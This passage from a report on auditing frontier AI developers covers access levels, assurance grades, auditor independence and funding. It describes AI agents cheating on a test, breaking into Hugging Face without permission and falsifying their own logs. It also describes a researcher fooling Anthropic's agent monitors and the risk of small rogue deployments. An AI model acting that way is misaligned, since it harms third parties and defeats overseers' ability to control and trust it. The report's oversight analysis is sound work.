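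## Access and levels of assurance for frontier AI

An assurance provider can report only on what the developer lets it examine. This limit matters more for frontier AI than for the triage tool, which the hospital could at least run on its own records. A frontier developer has many models, including some that no customer uses, and keeps most of the evidence about them private.

### What each kind of access can support

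Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help an amateur break into a company's computer network. The table shows what a provider could conclude with different kinds of access.

| What the provider can examine | A claim this can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | The developer's written policy requires a hacking test before release | Staff ran the test properly |
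| The public model, through queries | The provider got past the model's safeguards | The model would be harmless without its safeguards |
| A version with the safeguards off and its written reasoning visible | The model failed all 50 of the provider's hacking tasks | The model was incapable of passing them |
| The model's internals | Extra training on hacking barely improved its score | The developer has no more capable model in-house |
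| Training records | The logged computing time matches the training runs the developer declared | The logs are complete |
| Staff interviews and records of decisions | Managers saw the hacking results before approving the release | Managers will wait for the results next time |

An assurance provider with black-box access can query a model but can't see how it works. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators had only this at the end of 2025, usually on the same terms as ordinary users. If evaluators can turn the safeguards off, they can see what a criminal could do if the safeguards failed. Reading the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal that it is deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). With white-box access, the assurance provider can also study the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and retrain it to see whether it has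 abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out.

An assurance provider needs much more access to support a reassuring conclusion than an alarming one. If it gets past a model's safeguards using only the public product, it has shown that the safeguards can fail. To conclude that nobody could get past them, it would have to consider all the attacks it didn't try. A developer that restricts access therefore makes faults in its system harder to find, but also makes any favourable report less convincing.

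### Which risks an audit should cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most developed attempt to put degrees of access on a scale. Its lead author is Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a third party's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They count a model as frontier if its performance is at most a year behind the best, and exclude models whose weights anyone can download.

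They want audits to cover four categories of risk, and they compare these with what company policies and recent rules already include:

| Risk | Example | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses the model for a cyberattack | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | An AI agent permanently deletes important files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
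| Information security | A spy steals the model's weights | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

Brundage and colleagues checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI. The list covered all of them except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as accidents with driverless cars, and those that did little harm. This check is useful, but a database of reported incidents can't include thefts that nobody noticed or disasters that haven't happened yet. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

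### Why they would audit the whole company

An audit can be right about the model it examined and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier model is in use inside the company or at a single customer.
- The auditor tests a model with one set of filters and tools, and the developer then changes them.
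- Each part is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still complete it as a series of innocent-looking steps.
- The public product is secure, but the weights are poorly protected. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. Records of computing time could show a large training run that nobody had mentioned. Interviews could show that one team routinely cuts corners, which would be a reason to trust its documents less.

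The drawback is that a company is much harder to assess than a model. A provider with a fixed budget could learn a lot about one model's hacking ability, but if it spread that budget across the whole company, it would learn only a little about each part. There are also fewer agreed criteria for assessing a safety culture than for a hacking test. The paper acknowledges that a whole-company view is hard to achieve, and says that audits of single components are still worth doing if the report states what they leave out.

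### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal grades audits from AAL-1 to AAL-4 by how much confidence they justify. A high grade doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Access | Scope | What the auditor takes on trust | Can the auditor rule out deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, its reasoning, and a few internal documents and interviews | One system, usually for a few weeks | Most of what the company states | No |
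| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of logs, computing records, safety documents, and interviews across departments | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Only simple kinds, such as publishing just the best test results |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | The whole company, for several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Mostly, but not if the company has tampered with the monitoring or several parties collude |
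| AAL-4, very high | All of this plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The whole company, continuously | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Yes, as far as any system of checks can |

The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that in three weeks of testing, the auditor "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This has the same negative form as an accountant's limited assurance, and readers could mistake either for a pass. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one model.

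The weakness of AAL-2 is that it relies on samples. Suppose a developer gave its staff 200 new model versions last year and skipped the safety review for five of them. An auditor who checks 20 versions at random has about a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. But if the developer leaves those five off the list, the chance is zero, however many versions the auditor checks. To catch this, the auditor needs a list that the developer didn't write, such as a reliable record of everything the developer's computers ran. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would provide such records.

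The authors estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. AAL-4 is intended for uses as demanding as verifying an agreement between the US and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

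In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors agreed how to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and they called both dates uncertain.

### What developers opened up in 2025 and 2026

METR's work shows how much access can vary. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own AI, according to *Updates*, METR's dated list of publications. In this kind of review, an outsider checks the developer's own argument. METR read the unredacted version of at least one of these reports and agreed with its conclusion about the risk of AI sabotage. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's first such review among the earliest AAL-1 audits, although three of the paper's authors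 work at METR.

METR has also worked inside developers. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes, so METR thinks it would be very hard for current models to do the same. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported on three weeks of similar tests at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses. An outsider who could only query the public models would have learned little about either monitoring system.

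The broadest exercise was METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how their staff used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't hide a large one if the company actively looked for it. METR says this access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

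Some of the evidence still came from the companies' own statements. METR thinks monitoring a model's written reasoning is likely to work, partly because the four companies told METR they hadn't deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. Outsiders would struggle to verify this without the training records. METR didn't give the exercise an AAL grade. The exercise's breadth resembles AAL-2, but its reliance on company statements is closer to AAL-1.

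The UK's AI Security Institute also gets its access by agreement. The Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which its researchers look for vulnerabilities and help the developers strengthen their safeguards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, pre-release tests by the Institute and its US counterpart have found problems that developers then fixed. Government institutes have also been among the few to try deeper access, including to internal documents and models' reasoning.

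Much less is public about other engagements. Google DeepMind (2025) names Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI for deceptive behaviour, among the outside experts who carried out "extensive testing" of its models, including Gemini 3. "Extensive testing" could describe a few days of queries or several weeks with access to the model's internals. Contracts for this work are usually confidential, and developers have considerable influence over what outsiders test, when they test it and what they publish. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of such evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

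### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At OpenAI's invitation, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigated the agents' behaviour. They published both their findings and the terms they worked under, which makes this one of the best-documented cases of outside assurance at a frontier developer.

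*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions the investigators agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. The investigators were to establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the last question, whether the test itself had contributed.

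The agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators weren't asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. They also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI separately hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

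The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They received about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the place where the agents exchanged messages. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for data and rely on its assurance that the data was unredacted.

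The original plan was for two days. For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied a much larger set covering nearly all the agents that had posted messages. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report after both return visits. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, it would have received a report that looked confident but was based on a much poorer understanding of what happened.

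They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents knew they were exceeding their task, but they were trying to cheat on the test and were inclined to help one another. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The test contributed, because its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

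This strongly supports assessing companies as well as their products. METR had published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. However good that evaluation was, it couldn't show how a different, unreleased model would behave in OpenAI's internal tests.

The evidence was hard to trust. At least 7% of the agent records contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the ones the investigators found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. It made mistakes and sometimes accepted the agents' own accounts uncritically, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

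That analysis used roughly $400,000 of model usage, which OpenAI supplied free (also reported in Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). METR took no payment. The cost estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing* may be too low for work of this kind, because six days of model usage alone cost as much as the paper estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. To limit the damage from redaction, they stated at the top of the report that any removal important to their conclusions was marked in the text. One note marks the removal of details about how the research model was trained and used.

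OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account in advance and didn't check its claims, but someone reading both might easily assume they had.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for restricting access and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the US. The comparison is fair on scope, since the investigators couldn't extend their inquiry to OpenAI's safeguards or training. But a voluntary inquiry with published limits is much better than none, and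 OpenAI did provide more time and data when the investigators needed them.

The inquiry gives good grounds for believing that the agents collaborated and knew they were exceeding their task, but it provides no assurance that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### Whether the higher levels are any closer

None of this amounts to AAL-3, which requires access to everything for years. The investigators had deep access to one kind of evidence for six days. An AAL-3 auditor could have examined any part of OpenAI and traced events back to May, when OpenAI says its agents were already using unauthorised message boards in training.

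AAL-2 is closer to being met. Together, METR's engagements in 2026 included access to unreleased models, tests of internal monitoring and interviews with staff. But these were separate projects with separate terms, and no developer appears to have announced a single audit that meets the full AAL-2 description. The authors' judgement that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible still seems right in December 2026.

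### Keeping secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. A leak could give competitors valuable research or criminals a model without safeguards. Privacy law limits who can see some training data, and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An auditor that works for several developers could also carry ideas from one to another, even by accident.

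Attackers can also target auditors. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

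The simplest answer is for the auditor to work on the developer's premises or on a computer that the developer supplies and monitors. The evidence then stays under the developer's control, as in the Hugging Face inquiry. Companies considering a merger similarly use "clean teams", who see the other side's secrets but take no part in commercial decisions. However, the developer may be able to watch the auditor work and learn which questions the auditor is asking.

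Redaction is another answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the public could get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. Readers of the public version then have to trust the auditor that nothing important is missing. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the paper proposes that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as accounting standards already allow. That would remove much of the benefit of hiding something, provided the auditor could risk upsetting the client.

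A third, technical answer is to use a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip that can work on data without letting even the computer's owner read it. The enclave also produces a signed record of the software it is running, so both sides can check the software before they send anything secret.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. Each side prepared a fake version of its secret material. A researcher used the fakes to write a test program, which both sides reviewed and approved. The real model and test questions then went into the enclave encrypted. Only the researcher received the results, and the enclave was shut down and cleared.

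The process took 28 minutes, of which computation took only 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The case was also very easy, because the model treated as secret was GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and the test data consisted of five rows from a public biology dataset. The researcher could see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues also warn that in a larger system, the timing of signals between chips might leak information.

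The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect took place in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the earlier trial didn't meet this condition. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. They couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare withholding the questions to keeping an exam paper from a student until the exam.

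The pilot gave evaluators secure but not especially deep access, although MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) presents it as one way to provide the deep, secure access that auditors need. The evaluators sent questions and received answers, which is black-box access, and the model was a small one from a generation that Google had already replaced. An enclave can prove which model the evaluators tested, but someone still has to check that customers are using the same one.

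Secure computing could eventually allow outsiders to examine more than a model's answers. EleutherAI, a research group, has worked with OpenMined to let a third party analyse a private training dataset without revealing its contents. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. These methods work best when the auditor knows in advance exactly what to measure. The Hugging Face investigators often didn't know what to ask for until they had seen the previous batch of evidence, and some of what they needed had to come from OpenAI's staff themselves.

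## Independence: who chooses and pays the assurance provider

OpenAI invited the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, agreed the questions with them and paid for the model credits they used. Nothing suggests that they softened their findings. Such arrangements are typical. A developer usually chooses the assurance provider, sets the scope, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the provider again. Each of these powers can bias a finding in the developer's favour, even if everyone involved is honest.

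### How an honest finding can favour the client

Suppose three honest laboratories define an "urgent" patient slightly differently, and would find that the triage tool catches 88%, 91% and 94% of them. The developer can see from their published work which one tends to give high scores, so it hires that one. The 94% result is truthful, and the developer hasn't hidden a lower one, because the other two laboratories never tested the tool. But the hospital never learns that those equally careful laboratories would have reported lower figures.

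The developer can also ask the laboratory to test the tool only on adults who arrive during the day. The report will be accurate, but a hurried reader may assume it covers children and night shifts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so would benefit from stricter rules about who may do this work.

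Payment affects how much work the provider does and how it settles doubtful cases. A low fee pays for few tests, so the provider finds few faults. Suppose that of 1,000 urgent patients, the tool clearly caught 900 and clearly missed 60, while the records of the other 40 are ambiguous. The result is 94% if the laboratory counts the ambiguous cases as caught and 90% if it counts them as missed. A laboratory that likes its client may favour the higher figure without noticing.

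The prospect of being rehired also gives a laboratory a reason to be lenient. For example, if a laboratory earns £200,000 a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would cut its chance of being rehired from 90% to 60%, writing one would reduce its expected income next year by £60,000. Even if no laboratory gives in to this pressure, harsh laboratories will lose clients to lenient ones, so the average report will become more lenient.

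Providers that take no fee still face a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that evaluators may be under implicit pressure to avoid damaging findings because they need developers' cooperation to access future models. Losing access could be worse than losing a fee for a research group whose reputation depends on seeing unreleased models.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives change what auditors report comes from a two-year field experiment on factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

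The system's existing safeguards barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, required its teams to be recertified every two years, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings.

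The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random selection put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of the plant. It was fixed in advance at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
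- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this might happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

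Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant complying with the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors reported 7% of plants exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

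Some audit firms worked under both systems, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The higher fee isn't enough to explain it either. Doing the work properly cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. If nobody had checked, an auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing the readings.

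Because the researchers introduced the four parts as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because without repeat measurements auditors could simply keep the extra pay, and without assignment they could still win business through a reputation for leniency. The researchers also found some non-randomized evidence that accuracy pay helped further in the second year.

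### What carries over from pollution to AI

Similar incentives arise in AI assurance, because developers also choose and pay the people who check them. An assurance fee far below the cost of the necessary tests is as bad a sign for a triage tool as for a textile plant. Much of the remedy could work for the triage tool too. A health authority could assign laboratories at random, pay them a fixed fee, and have a second laboratory rerun a fifth of the tests on the same records using the same definition of "urgent".

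Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because everyone agreed on what to measure. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results. Some of the most serious AI risks have no agreed measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment test results, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

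If two assessors disagree about a risk like this, it is hard to tell whether one was lenient or they used different methods. Paying assessors for accuracy would be worse than useless, because there is no true value to compare their assessments against, so the payments would reward them for agreeing with one another.

The market for frontier AI assessment is also much smaller. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, and any of them could measure the same pollutants. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation, and their organisations tend to specialise, for example in biological risks or deception. Random assignment could therefore give a deception evaluation to a group that specialises in biological risks.

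Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and a plant that refused one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Most AI developers, by contrast, can decline a provider they don't like. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### Enron and PIP

Two well-known scandals show what can happen when the client has too much influence or too much warning.

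The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and overstating profits. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. When an Andersen accounting specialist objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed the specialist from its work for the company. Andersen lacked the safeguard of a strict separation between auditing a client and selling it other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many such services to the public companies they audit.

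Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was PIP's notified body under EU law and certified its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it too, which is true, but the way it conducted its visits made it easy to deceive.

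The safeguard missing at PIP was an unannounced inspection covering the product and the purchasing records. The court held that the law at the time didn't generally require one unless there was evidence of a problem. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device manufacturers at least once every five years.

Better rules on financial ties might have helped with Enron, but they probably wouldn't have exposed PIP. Even a provider with no financial ties can be fooled if the client knows when and what it will inspect, just as Volkswagen used software to cheat on official emissions tests.

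### Disclosing ties and waiting before changing sides

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt. AEF-1, the evaluation standard described in the previous section, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest and includes a checklist for doing so. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations that includes METR.

In the blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds large gaps in that checklist. The checklist covers people who work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but has no specific question about people who recently left or have a job offer. In METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the correct answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned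 this from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the question required. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

A provider's ties to a developer's competitors matter too, because they could make it too harsh. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of the assessors it would embed in its organisation. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the arrangement. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

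Disclosure leaves all four of the developer's powers in place, and readers have to decide how much to discount the report, which they may do badly. In a 2005 experiment, published as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict of interest, and that the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure is still useful, mainly because it lets journalists, regulators and rival providers find patterns.

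A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and an organisation that assesses it. This reduces the temptation to please a future employer and the awkwardness of judging former colleagues. However, people who recently worked at a frontier developer are among the few who know where problems might be hidden. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting them work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it. The lead auditor would hold no shares in the developer and might have to sign the findings personally, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

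The paper also recommends that audit firms avoid depending on any one client for a large share of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%. A firm that audited only the five leading AI developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20% of its income from each, which exceeds both limits. The paper acknowledges that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

### Standard contract terms

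If every developer had to offer the same terms, none could look for a provider willing to accept weaker ones. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about assessors who work inside AI companies. Under the letter's conditions, payment couldn't depend on the findings, and the developer couldn't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. The evaluator would have full editorial control and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

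The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed that month, makes a much looser commitment. Its signatories agreed to use independent external auditors or evaluators, but according to Desai, the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both meet the commitment with very different assessments.

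Even good terms leave the developer with considerable power. The agreement for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

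METR's disclosure terms at least let readers know how much they can't check. The Forum's letter would restrict redactions to a few purposes, but these include protecting intellectual property, so Anthropic might have been able to make many of the same redactions under it. A standard contract also can't make a developer invite the same evaluator back.

### Who else could pay

In September 2026, Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* reported that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own standard, given in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it.

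Accenture is so large that one evaluation contract hardly matters to it, but it also has other business ties to Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Forum's condition on other significant business seems aimed at this kind of relationship, which is also the closest parallel to the Enron case.

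An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several other ways to pay auditors. Each would weaken the link between developer and provider, but each has its own problem:

| Who pays | Why it might help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they misjudge a risk | Many are excluding AI, and they care mainly about losses they cover |
| A pool run by a regulator | A developer can't reward or punish its auditor | Politicians could cut the budget after an unwelcome report |
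| Business customers in high-risk sectors | They want to know whether the system works | Each has a reason to wait for another to pay |
| The whole industry, through a levy | The cost is spread widely | The largest companies may gain influence over the fund |

The authors think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they don't recommend any model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The Gujarat study is one of the few sources of such evidence. In January 2026, the authors called for progress by the end of the year. As of December, most of that progress consists of proposals.

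Cost needn't be the obstacle to independence. A levy of 0.01% on a company with $10 billion in yearly sales would raise $1 million, the paper's lowest estimate for an AAL-2 audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a pooled fund of this kind. It argues that many assessors are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. A pool would reduce that dependence, as long as a company couldn't stop contributing whenever it disliked a report.

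Charitable donations support many non-profit evaluators, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, disputes that they are the most independent source of funding. Some of the billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that checked those companies for pollution.

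The comparison is a little unfair, because some of these donors and evaluators are among the industry's harsher critics, and a shared funder is a much weaker tie than a contract with the client. Bak-Coleman also doesn't show that any particular finding was biased. But the argument is about whether the public has good reason to trust the arrangement. METR's own policy similarly requires staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

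### Assignment by a third body

Pooled funding alone doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient provider. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), proposes that the US government create a clearinghouse to accredit and oversee auditors. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees, and the clearinghouse would choose the auditor for each job.

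Of the current proposals, the clearinghouse comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, because it combines assignment with payment through an intermediary. To account for specialisation, it could choose at random among the auditors qualified for a particular risk. It could also pay a second auditor to repeat part of the work wherever an agreed measure exists.

The scheme's weak point is that participation would be voluntary. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out, and one that received a bad result could leave. Developers could therefore still escape a critical auditor by dropping the whole scheme. Governments could discourage them from leaving by buying only from participating developers, although that wouldn't affect a company with no interest in government contracts.

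A government body can also come under political pressure. The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and presents government supervision of private auditors as a way for agencies to keep a meaningful role. This makes sense, but a clearinghouse that decides who inspects the country's most powerful companies would be an obvious target for lobbying. Publishing the assignment rules and choosing auditors at random where possible would make interference easier to spot.

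### An overseer for the auditors

After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Before that, the large accountancy firms had mostly reviewed one another's work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body for AI. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious violations for enforcement. It might check quality by having a second auditor redo an audit with the same access as the first. The paper also recommends protecting the body from capture through diverse funding, many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and a role for several governments in appointing the board.

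An overseer mainly creates a chance that someone will catch a careless or biased auditor, as repeat measurements did in Gujarat. The American version left the other incentives largely unchanged, since public companies still hire and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress didn't adopt the idea.

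The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has had mixed results. In 2023 its inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The inspections expose failures that would otherwise stay hidden, but two decades of oversight haven't solved the problem.

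An overseer of AI assurance providers could check fairly easily whether a provider ran the tests it described, disclosed its ties and reported all its results. It would struggle to judge whether the provider was right that a model won't resist human control, and repeating the measurements wouldn't settle the matter. The overseer would probably have to start by policing providers' conduct, and leave the harder question of whether their conclusions are right until researchers agree on better methods.

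### Whom the assessment protects

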